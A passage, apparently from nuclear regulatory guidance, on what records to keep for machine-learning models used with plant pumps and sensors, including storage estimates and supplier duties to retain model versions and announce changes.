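- the output, with any confidence score or warning, and what staff saw on the screen
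- the explanation method, its settings and its reference data
- what staff decided, when they decided it and what else they checked
- sensor calibrations, plant modifications, drift alarms and past impact assessments

Sensor data is easy to store. One hundred pump models with five inputs each would use about 4.4 million hourly readings a year, or around 35 megabytes. Access to old versions of a model may be harder to secure if a supplier runs the model on its own computers and doesn't keep the versions it replaces. ONR expects supply arrangements to support secure and traceable updates, so the licensee should require the supplier to keep every version the plant has used and to announce changes before making them.
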